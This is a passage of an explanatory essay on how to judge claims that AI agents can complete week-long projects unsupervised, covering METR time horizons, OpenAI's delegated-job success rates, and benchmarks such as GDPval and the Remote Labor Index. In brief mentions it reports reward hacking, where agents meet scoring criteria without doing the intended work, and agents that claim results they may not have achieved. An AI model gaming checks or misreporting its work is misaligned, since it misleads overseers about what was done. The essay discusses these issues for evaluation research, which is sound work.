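# What would count as a credible demonstration that AI agents can complete week-long projects unsupervised

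## What exactly would have to be demonstrated?

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents now write and debug code, manage email and shop for goods, and they can work for hours on their own, according to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST. If an agent could complete without human help a week-long project, meaning one that would take a skilled person about 40 working hours, a business could hand over whole pieces of work instead of single steps. People disagree about whether any agent can do this, partly because they mean different things by "project", "week" and "can".

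A model by itself only produces output. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the scaffold "processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls, and returns results". Many engineers call it a "harness", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a vocabulary that has grown faster than any shared understanding of it. Because a model can fail in one scaffold and succeed in another, a successful run is evidence about a particular model in a particular scaffold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the nonprofit, which evaluates AI systems, uses a small practice set to choose a scaffold for each model and repairs spurious failures before it scores anything.

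### Where the question came from

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* forecast that agents would be capable of "a wide range of week-long tasks" between early 2027 and early 2029 if the trend of the previous six years continued for another two to four years. Agents at the time almost always succeeded on tasks that take a person less than four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. METR wrote that they could not carry out substantive projects by themselves.

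The forecast rests on a measure called the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper behind the forecast, timed skilled professionals on most of a set of software and research tasks and estimated the rest. They then ran each agent about eight times on every task, counted successes and failures, and fitted a curve:

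p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. For o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, h was about 110 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, growing from 110 minutes to 40 hours would take roughly four and a half doublings, or about 31 months, reaching 40 hours in late 2027, but progress has been faster. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours and gave only a one-in-five chance of its passing 40. By March, Cotra (2026) had called those forecasts much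 too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reported that by November the newest models were passing benchmark tasks that take people about a work week.

Read literally, the forecast has come true early, but it covers less than its wording suggests. METR wrote of week-long "tasks" and, later in the same post, month-long "projects", as if a project were just a longer task. The curve describes tasks that a computer can score, at a 50% success rate, and someone handing over a week's work will usually want more than that.

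### What makes a project open-ended

Here, an open-ended project is one whose brief leaves choices to the worker and whose result no automatic test can fully judge. Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop wants an online booking system that lets customers book repairs, prevents double bookings, and is ready by the start of the season. An automatic test can check that two customers can't take the same slot. But the worker also has to decide for the owner how long a brake repair slot should last, whether to ask for a deposit, and what to do with the appointments already in the paper diary. No automatic test can settle those questions, or whether the person at the counter can use the screen with a queue waiting.

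METR's tasks, by contrast, are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that software can evaluate. This makes them fair to the people and agents who attempt them and makes hundreds of runs affordable, but it also makes them less like ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as a changing environment or limited resources, and agents did worse on the messier ones even when the tasks took people equally long. Agents were improving at a similar pace on both kinds, so the gap is not evidence of a ceiling, but a result on tidy tasks overstates what the same agent would manage in the shop.

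A week-long project also has to be a single project. Forty unrelated one-hour repairs to forty websites would fill a week, but anyone could split them among forty workers. METR applies this rule to its own tasks, counting a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The parts of the booking system, by contrast, depend on each other. The way the worker stores appointments on Monday limits what the reminder emails can do on Thursday, and an early mistake may not show until the end.

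### Three meanings of a week

"A week" can mean 40 hours of human labour, seven days on the calendar, or seven days of an agent running, and these can easily differ. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. This was an open-world evaluation, meaning a test on one or a few long, real tasks, judged mainly by close reading of what the agent did. The agent took about 45 minutes to build and submit the app. Apple's decision came ten days later, and repeatedly checking for it cost about $975 of the roughly $1,000 total. The project took about ten days both on the calendar and in running time, nearly all of it waiting, but neither figure measures how much human work the agent replaced.

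A week of human work might also take an agent much less than a week. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. At five times human speed, an agent would get through 40 hours of human work in eight hours. An agent that ran without a break for seven days would log 168 hours, one more than the 167 working hours that Kwa and colleagues count as a human month.

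From here on, "week-long" describes a project that would take a skilled person about 40 working hours, however long the agent takes. Human labour is the measure that matters for most purposes, because it is what a client pays for and a slow or idle agent cannot inflate it. Running time is still worth reporting, since an agent has more chances to lose track of its work over a long run, but a long run is not an achievement in itself.

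Labour hours are also an imperfect measure, because they depend on who does the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave a small set of METR's internal software fixes to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A job that takes a newcomer 40 hours might therefore take an insider 2 to 8. For the bicycle shop, the natural comparison is a competent freelancer who has never seen the business. Anyone presenting a demonstration should state whose hours they are counting and what kind of work was done. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its measure, puts time horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The booking system would probably need both kinds of work, since it involves writing code and clicking through the payment provider's sign-up forms.

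### Three claims, and what each one needs

A demonstration could support any of three claims about projects of this kind:

- **Feasibility**: an agent can do one, because it has done so at least once.
- **Reliability**: an agent usually succeeds when someone gives it one.
- **Substitution**: a client could hire the agent in place of a person.

Much of the disagreement over published runs comes from confusing feasibility with substitution. When Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used a team of Claude agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days, while critics saw something well short of what a competent compiler engineer would deliver. Kapoor and colleagues, who recount the episode, recommend that evaluators state what capability they are measuring and what a success would imply. If that had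 been clear in this case, the two camps might have found that they agreed about feasibility and were arguing about substitution.

Feasibility is the easiest to establish, since one genuine success is enough. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that one success is weak evidence about the next attempt, because an agent that fails nineteen times in twenty will still succeed now and then.

Assessing reliability requires defining "usually" as a success rate. METR reports time horizons at 50% and 80% success, and 80% is the more natural choice because few people would say that an agent usually succeeds if it fails half the time. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. If that ratio still held, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of only about 7 to 10 hours.

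Whether an agent can replace a person depends on the work as well as the agent. METR warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean that people can delegate tasks up to that length. It says that some work, where failures are serious and hard to spot, is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Where failures are minor and obvious, a much lower rate may be enough. The shop owner can reject an ugly logo at a glance and ask for another, but has no quick way to see that a booking system will start losing appointments in its third week.

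A fair test would also compare agents with real workers, who sometimes fail. In the longer task sets that Kwa and colleagues used, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. METR says people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often freelancers fail to deliver, but it is a reason not to expect perfection from agents when nobody expects it from people.

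No body has set an official standard for any of the three claims. The initiative that NIST launched in February 2026 covers industry standards, open protocols, and the security and identity of agents, but includes no test of whether an agent can finish a project. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which was open for comment in late November, addresses the separate question of how much people gain from an AI system's help. Researchers have not agreed on a method either. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed published open-world evaluations and found that almost every one lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, or a joint account of cost and capability. They call their recommendations preliminary. The criteria in the table come from evaluation practice of this kind, and another author might divide them differently.

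| Criterion | Feasibility | Reliability | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance: a client, or a stand-in, judges the work good enough to pay for or use | Needed once | Needed on most projects | Needed at the rate the work demands |
| No intervention: nobody changes what the agent does or delivers after the start | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Projects fixed in advance | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
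| Repeated attempts on many projects | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Cost no higher than a human worker's, checking included | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Independent checking | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Every claim must show that the work was accepted and that nobody intervened, because that is what completing a project unsupervised means. Without acceptance, nobody has established that the agent delivered what the client wanted. If a person steps in halfway to correct the design, the run shows what the agent and that person can do together.

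The projects must be fixed in advance to show that an agent is reliable, though not to show that it can complete a project at all. If a company tries fifty projects, fails at forty-nine and publishes only the one that worked, it has still shown that its agent can complete a project. But the publication is worthless as evidence of reliability, because readers can't tell that the true success rate is 2%. Preregistration solves this problem by requiring the company to publish the tasks, or the rule for drawing them, along with the success criteria and the planned analysis, before any run. Repeated attempts on many projects then provide an estimate of the success rate.

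Cost matters only if the claim is that agents can substitute for human workers. An agent that spends $50,000 on the bicycle shop's booking system has still built it, and could build another just as reliably, but no shop would hire it. The cost should also include the time the owner spends checking whether the system works.

Even a single success needs independent checking. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that books flights may end its run by saying it has made the booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A week-long project involves far more claims to check, and the company that ran the agent often has an interest in the result.

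## Agents now pass benchmark tasks that take people a week: why is that not enough?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's chart of time horizons on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal, the strongest agents can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. But OpenAI had reported two days earlier that in October, when its own staff gave agents research jobs that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished fewer than half of them.

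Both results can be true because METR counts successes on tasks it built so that software could score them, while OpenAI counts how often its staff could leave an agent alone with real work. Someone handing over a week-long project is in much the same position as OpenAI's staff.

### From stopwatch to horizon

The human times behind a horizon come from skilled professionals, typically about four per task, who work as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one slow worker less weight than an ordinary average would. If three people took 4, 8 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is 8 hours and the ordinary average is 9.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured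 time, for instance because too few people succeeded.

METR now gives each agent six independent attempts at every task, with limits on time and how much text it can process. It also checks the runs for reward hacking, in which an agent meets the scoring criteria without doing what they were designed to test. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

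METR then reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the fitted logistic curve. How far apart they lie depends only on β, the steepness of the curve. With logarithms to base 2:

80% horizon = h / 2^(1.39 / β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4, since an 80% success rate is odds of four to one. If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by almost half.

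Agents tend to succeed consistently on some tasks near their 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. So an agent with a 40-hour horizon can probably do some 40-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never. A client with one project doesn't know in advance which kind of task it is, and running the agent again may not help.

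### The November update

By early 2026, agents were outgrowing METR's tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger suite, because an agent that passes nearly everything leaves too few failures to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Cotra had doubted that METR's evaluation team could build software tasks long enough to keep up with agents through the end of the year.

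Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, says the November update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some more open-ended ones. Faisal, relaying a report in The Information, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models whose time horizon has reached a work week, and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, a pace at which the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

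Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates. Timing people on them would be expensive, because four attempts at a single 40-hour task would use 160 hours of expert labour, and some of those attempts would fail. But if an expert estimates 40 hours for a task that takes 25, every agent that passes it is credited with completing a 40-hour task.

METR also tried agents on work that calls for judgement, and they did less well. They did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to assess, but reports of the results conflict. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar". Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on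 judgement-heavy work. Newsroom America's two statements could both be true if an evaluation can clear METR's bar without being useful, but neither outlet explains this. On the most generous reading, the best agents have only just reached an acceptable standard in designing evaluations, although they can complete checkable tasks that take people a week.

One likely reason for the difference is how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, which is easiest when a program can check the answer. A program can also check most of METR's tasks, so they test agents on the kind of work where training has helped most. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much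 on work that is harder to check. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm.

A horizon can also understate what an agent can do. Cotra pointed to agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a large game to a new platform, any of which would take a person weeks or months. The agents did better than their measured horizons suggested, though not perfectly. All of these projects were very well specified, so the agent could keep comparing its work with a clear target, whereas the bicycle shop's booking system has no such target for how long a brake repair slot should last.

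### How exact is "a week"?

METR treats the time a person needs for each task as a known quantity. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reruns the analysis with uncertainty in those times included. If the people METR timed were all faster or all slower than typical, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

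METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it averages completion times, so a task that half the people fail is assigned the average time of those who finished. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises agents' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

The trend is much steadier than the individual horizons. Its doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that stretches all the horizons equally doesn't change how fast they grow. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress. So if an error of that size means agents didn't truly have a 40-hour horizon in November, they should have one by about March, if the pace holds. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger workers may have done the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This bias could change the trend itself, and METR's published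 data can't rule it out.

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption when they analyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that difficulty barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller improvement than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Their model predicted success on tasks not used to fit it better than a straight-line version did, on all twelve scores they used.

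They don't dispute the exponential growth, and they found the relationship close to straight above 30 minutes, which is mildly reassuring about long horizons. But their data came from the suite with only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so they could easily have missed another flat stretch between, say, 20 and 60 hours. If there is one, agents could go from below a week to above it without becoming much more capable.

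The time a task takes a person may also be the wrong measure of difficulty for some kinds of work. On METR's software tasks, it predicts fairly well whether an agent will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies that found a much weaker link for understanding video and across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where the link is weak, knowing that a project would take a person 40 hours doesn't help much to predict whether an agent can do it.

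### What happens to work that people hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the report of 18 November, covers jobs that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI grouped the jobs by how long each would have taken a person, and estimated how often coding agents completed them without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

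| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still regards people as central to AI development.

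These numbers are in one respect less reliable than METR's, because OpenAI estimated both the human effort and the success rates itself, without timing a group of workers on the same jobs. Researchers also sometimes interrupt a job because they have changed their minds about what they want, so an interrupted job is not always one the agent would have failed.

The overall success rate also depends on the mix of jobs. METR gives every agent the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change as agents improve. At the rates above, an agent would succeed on 52% of jobs if half were monitoring and half were inference code. If the researchers grew more ambitious and made four in five jobs inference code, the same agent would succeed on only 36%.

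Something like this has probably been happening. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report under the same main title, described agents as handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. If the jobs within each time band also became harder, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. But researchers also learn which jobs an agent can manage and how to brief it, which raises the success rate even if the agent hasn't changed. The figures also exclude the jobs that researchers still keep for themselves.

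Fitting the kind of curve METR uses through the table's two figures for each month, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a rough time horizon. The 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which is a doubling every five months. Extended to 40 hours, the October curve gives a success rate of about one in eight. That last figure is little more than a guess, because the curve is fitted to only two points and 40 hours is far outside the range they cover. It is consistent with agents completing some week-long jobs on their own, but not reliably.

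According to the September report, OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the 35% result on jobs of four to eight hours, because OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction and requires only that it can do such tasks, not that it usually does them alone.

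### Naam's comparison

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares evidence from real work with evidence from benchmarks. For real work, it uses company data from OpenAI's November report and Google's published description of its Gemini 4 Argon model, and derives from each the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For benchmarks, it converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, into METR-style horizons.

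For the same models, the converted benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. Naam also compared the companies' figures with the 26.7-hour converted horizon of the best model available on 1 September, and got ratios of 133 and 177. Those ratios imply that agents reached 80% success only on jobs of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer, because the larger pair also includes the difference between the best model and the ones in the company data.

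Naam concludes that the benchmark charts, and the forecasts that extend them, badly mislead people about what AI can do in real work. This criticism applies more fairly to forecasters who treat METR's chart as a measure of ordinary work than to METR, which warns against reading its time horizon that way. Naam also acknowledges that METR has been working to close the gap between benchmarks and real work.

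One of three objections Naam addresses in an addendum is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. The conversion adds its own error, and METR did not measure the 26.7-hour figure. But even if the converted horizons were three times too long, the gap would still be elevenfold.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This can't be ruled out, because Anthropic has not released comparable figures and Naam could use hardly any of its data. If it is true, agents at Anthropic do better on real work than these numbers suggest, but that would not explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's own jobs than their benchmark scores imply.

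The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but real work includes requests that rest on a mistake and experiments that can't work. If 15% of jobs are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80%, however short the jobs are. This is a good reason to distrust an 80% horizon taken from company data, but removing impossible jobs doesn't seem to close the gap with benchmark results. Removing an assumed 15% from OpenAI's October figures lengthens the rough 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 3.5, and about doubles the 80% horizon, from 16 minutes to half an hour.

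So the gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Naam also argues that it is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The rough curves from OpenAI's table show a similar pattern, with the 50% horizon more than doubling between March and October while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents became much better at long jobs without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The agents themselves may be the reason, or a steady share of the short jobs may be impossible or badly explained.

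### Two ways to make a test longer

Benchmark designers have also tried to test longer work directly. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance Seed, the AI research team of the Chinese company that created TikTok, has 134 tasks that took experts an estimated 57.2 hours on average and up to 320. The tasks include rewriting parts of large production programs, building machine-checked proofs, and preparing financial or legal documents. Five AI models each made three 12-hour attempts at every task.

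The average task is thus longer than a week-long project, but the results don't show agents completing such projects. The designers chose tasks with so much room for improvement that no current agent could reach the top score, and they recorded the best score so far at each moment instead of success or failure. Averaged over all the tasks, the scores followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

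S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling the agent approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steeply the score rises. If β were 1, each extra hour would add less than the one before, and an agent that needed two hours to reach half its ceiling would need six to reach three quarters and 18 to reach 90%.

The averages fit this curve almost perfectly, but individual tasks showed long plateaus, sudden jumps and setbacks, so the curve is little help in predicting how a single project will go. Agents that kept going in one continuous run did better than agents that restarted from scratch, so they were using earlier experience. This finding bears directly on week-long work.

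The agents also got feedback that many clients would not provide. During a run, an agent can submit its work to a separate judge, which applies hidden tests or private grading criteria and returns a score or a diagnosis, and the agent can then revise. ByteDance Seed added this to measure how agents learn from feedback, and for professional documents the rounds of criticism imitate a client's reviews. For the bicycle shop, this would be like having an expert on call who already knew what the owner would complain about. The suite also leaves out tasks that are difficult mainly because they require using a graphical interface, such as clicking through a payment provider's forms.

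*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that span several weeks of simulated time but need not add up to 40 hours of work. It replays real news, market prices and social media posts from those weeks and sets eight tasks, such as sending a daily digest, raising an alert before a market moves, or acting for a broker before a deadline. The tasks are difficult because agents must act at the right moment, day after day, without reminders.

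Agents failed in ways that a short test would miss. One, running on a Claude Haiku model, sent its digest properly for a week, went idle for three weeks, and then tried on the last day to deliver everything it had missed. Others settled on a poor routine at the start and kept to it. When the task was to spot Reddit posts that would become popular, an agent that checked every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, while runs of the same model that checked every six hours scored 38.

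Jin and colleagues also examined why scores varied among the five strongest models. On every task, differences between repeated runs of the same model with the same setup explained more of the variation than either the choice of model or the way the scaffold woke it up. A single good month-long run is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will perform the next month.

These results are weaker evidence about the limits of the best agents. To keep costs down, Jin and colleagues mostly tested cheap models, and skipped stronger ones where a cheaper model from the same family had already used up $20 in a run. Some of the cheap models did routine tasks perfectly, and a scaffold that woke the agent on a schedule prevented some of the worst failures on browser tasks. A better scaffold might also have prevented the three-week sleep.

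### What a 40-hour horizon is evidence for

A 50% horizon of 40 hours is good evidence that agents can complete well-defined, week-long tasks that a program can score. It is better evidence than a single impressive run because it comes from repeated attempts at many tasks. It doesn't show that agents can complete open-ended projects of that length, and OpenAI's figures suggest that the equivalent horizon on real research work was closer to two hours in October.

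Still, the gap looks temporary. Going from 2.2 hours to 40 requires a little over four doublings, which would take 15 months at METR's latest pace and 21 at the slower pace in OpenAI's figures. If growth continues, agents would reach a 50% horizon of a week on delegated research in the first half of 2028. This estimate depends on a few uncertain percentages, and it assumes people will be able to tell whether an agent has succeeded at a 40-hour job when no program can score the result.

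## Who decides that the project is done?

When an agent delivers the bicycle shop's booking system, someone has to decide whether it is good enough. Software could run tests on it. A professional could compare it with a freelancer's version without knowing which is which. A grader could inspect it from a shop owner's point of view. Or the real owner could pay for it and use it to run the shop.

These judges are listed in order of realism. The more realistic ones are slower and more expensive to use, which is why so many published results come from automatic tests and so few from paying clients. The same work can also pass with one judge and fail with another.

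### Automatic tests

An automatic test costs little to run, applies the same criteria to every agent, and catches the faults its author had in mind, such as double bookings. It is much less likely to reveal code so tangled that the next developer will have to start again.

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with a fuller review of the same work. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, attempted 18 jobs from two large open-source software projects. Each job had taken the maintainers, who look after the code, between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent couldn't see the maintainers' tests, and 38% of its attempts passed them all. METR's researchers then read 15 of the solutions and judged whether a maintainer could merge them into the project's official code without substantial extra work. None met that standard, including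 the four that had passed every test.

All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. One got the core of the job wrong in a way the maintainers' tests missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four, about a third of the time a typical job had taken the maintainers. Passing the maintainers' tests was therefore fair evidence that the agent had solved the main problem, but it didn't reliably show that the work was finished.

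None of the four solutions was fit to merge, but with so small a sample, the true rate of mergeable solutions could be as high as about one half. The model is also old, and its scaffold was basic. METR's reviewers had not written the original code, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software fixes, is open to the same doubt because it counts a fix as successful if it passes the original developers' tests. The best models were passing 70% to 75% of it in August 2025, but METR thought it unlikely that they could fully resolve that share of real requests. Researchers have since audited SWE-bench solutions by asking whether maintainers would accept them. Kapoor and colleagues think such audits partly fix the problem but don't show the most an agent could do with a bigger budget.

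Agents have improved greatly since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so today's agents might score above zero. But METR's November 2026 update showed that the gap persisted after that model.

### Experts who compare work blind

In GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, professionals rather than software judge the work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. One task is to prepare a quote for a buyer of medical equipment, and another is to write up an insurance investigation from two field reports. A task takes a professional seven hours on average, though the longest take several weeks.

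On a subset of 220 tasks, graders from the relevant occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, beat or tied with the human professional 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the top score had reached 74% by February 2026, with GPT-5.2 Pro winning 60% of comparisons and tying 14%.

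Expert graders notice problems that tests miss. Most of the models lost mainly because they didn't follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting. Hiding who did the work also keeps graders from marking it down because an AI did it. The work wasn't fully anonymous, though, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

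Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and graders made independent mistakes, one grader would be right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 92%. A panel is therefore much more reliable than a single expert, even when the expert spends an hour grading.

An expert can prefer one of two booking systems even if both lose appointments, and if both work well, the shop could also have used the one the expert ranked second. A win rate of 74% therefore doesn't mean that clients would accept 74% of the work.

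GDPval also provides little evidence about week-long projects. Its average task is about a day's work, and the request comes with all the context the worker needs. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out what a job requires is often part of the job, and they found that models did worse when given less context.

Many newer GDPval results come from automated graders instead of human experts. OpenAI's researchers built one that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but they don't consider it a full substitute. Kapoor and colleagues note that people commonly report a version called GDPval-AA, which a language model grades. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, also used GDPval tasks with an AI model as the judge. Two GDPval scores may therefore not be comparable unless the same kind of judge produced them.

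### Graders who stand in for the client

In the Remote Labor Index (RLI), graders put themselves in the client's place. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that provides data for AI developers, built the index from work that people had already done (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They hired 358 experienced freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They found a few dozen more projects elsewhere online or commissioned them. After several rounds of review, 240 projects remained.

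Each project consists of a brief, the files a worker needs, and the work that a professional delivered. Clients had paid for most of that work, so it had usually satisfied a real client already. Many projects are open-ended. One is to make two "fun" Halloween advertisements using the client's recipe photographs, with most of the design left to the worker.

#### How many of the projects are a week long?

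The professionals reported their own hours and prices. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, but a few very large projects raise both averages. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the longest took 450 hours and the most expensive cost $22,500. Among the public examples that Brand and Burnham describe, interior designs for an apartment took 22 hours, an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" took 30, and a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations took 60.

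Most of the projects are therefore much shorter than a week. Mazeika and colleagues found that the times were roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The mean and median are enough to fix the shape of such a curve:

σ = √(2 · ln(28.9 / 11.5)) ≈ 1.36

share of 40 hours or more = 1 − Φ(ln(40 / 11.5) / 1.36) ≈ 18%

Here σ is the spread of the logarithms, ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. About 43 of the 240 projects would then be at least a week long. Only about 24 would take between 30 and 50 hours, which is closer to what most people mean by a week's work. These counts are rough because 16% of the projects have no recorded time and freelancers often rounded their hours.

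#### What the index leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires physical labour, a team, conversation with the client or access to the client's live systems. They also excluded work that can't be evaluated immediately, such as search engine optimisation, and work that their viewing software couldn't display, such as back-end development (the code that runs on a server). Most writing is missing too, partly because AI could already do many content-writing jobs. The remaining projects lean towards video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture.

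The bicycle shop's booking system would break several of these rules. Much of it is back-end code, it has to connect to the shop's live payment account, and some of its worst faults would appear only after weeks of use. A high score on the RLI would therefore be only indirect evidence that an agent could build it. But leaving out the writing jobs that AI already did well lowers the agents' scores, so the exclusions don't all favour them.

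#### How graders decide

A grader reads the brief, studies the professional's work and then examines the agent's. The grader decides whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that a reasonable client would accept it, and rates it as not good enough, as good or better. Three graders judge each project independently and the majority decides. The headline score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's.

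The team had tried detailed checklists, but some work, especially design, could meet every item and still look unprofessional. Graders who judged the work as a whole caught this, along with cruder failures such as an eight-second video when eight minutes were required, or a house that changed appearance from one view to the next. If the professional's work had minor flaws, graders allowed the agent similar ones.

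Graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they could tell which projects deserved to pass, because almost every project failed. Two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. If they each passed 41% at random, they would agree only about half the time, so the same agreement at today's scores would be much stronger evidence. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents improved, and suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

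Better evidence comes from the team's own checks. They re-examined all the AI work that graders had passed, and two of them regraded a random sample of 50 comparisons and found no work that graders had wrongly failed. Checking every pass was easy when the best agent passed on about six projects, but at a pass rate of 41.3% there would be about 99 to check.

#### From 2.5% to 41.3%

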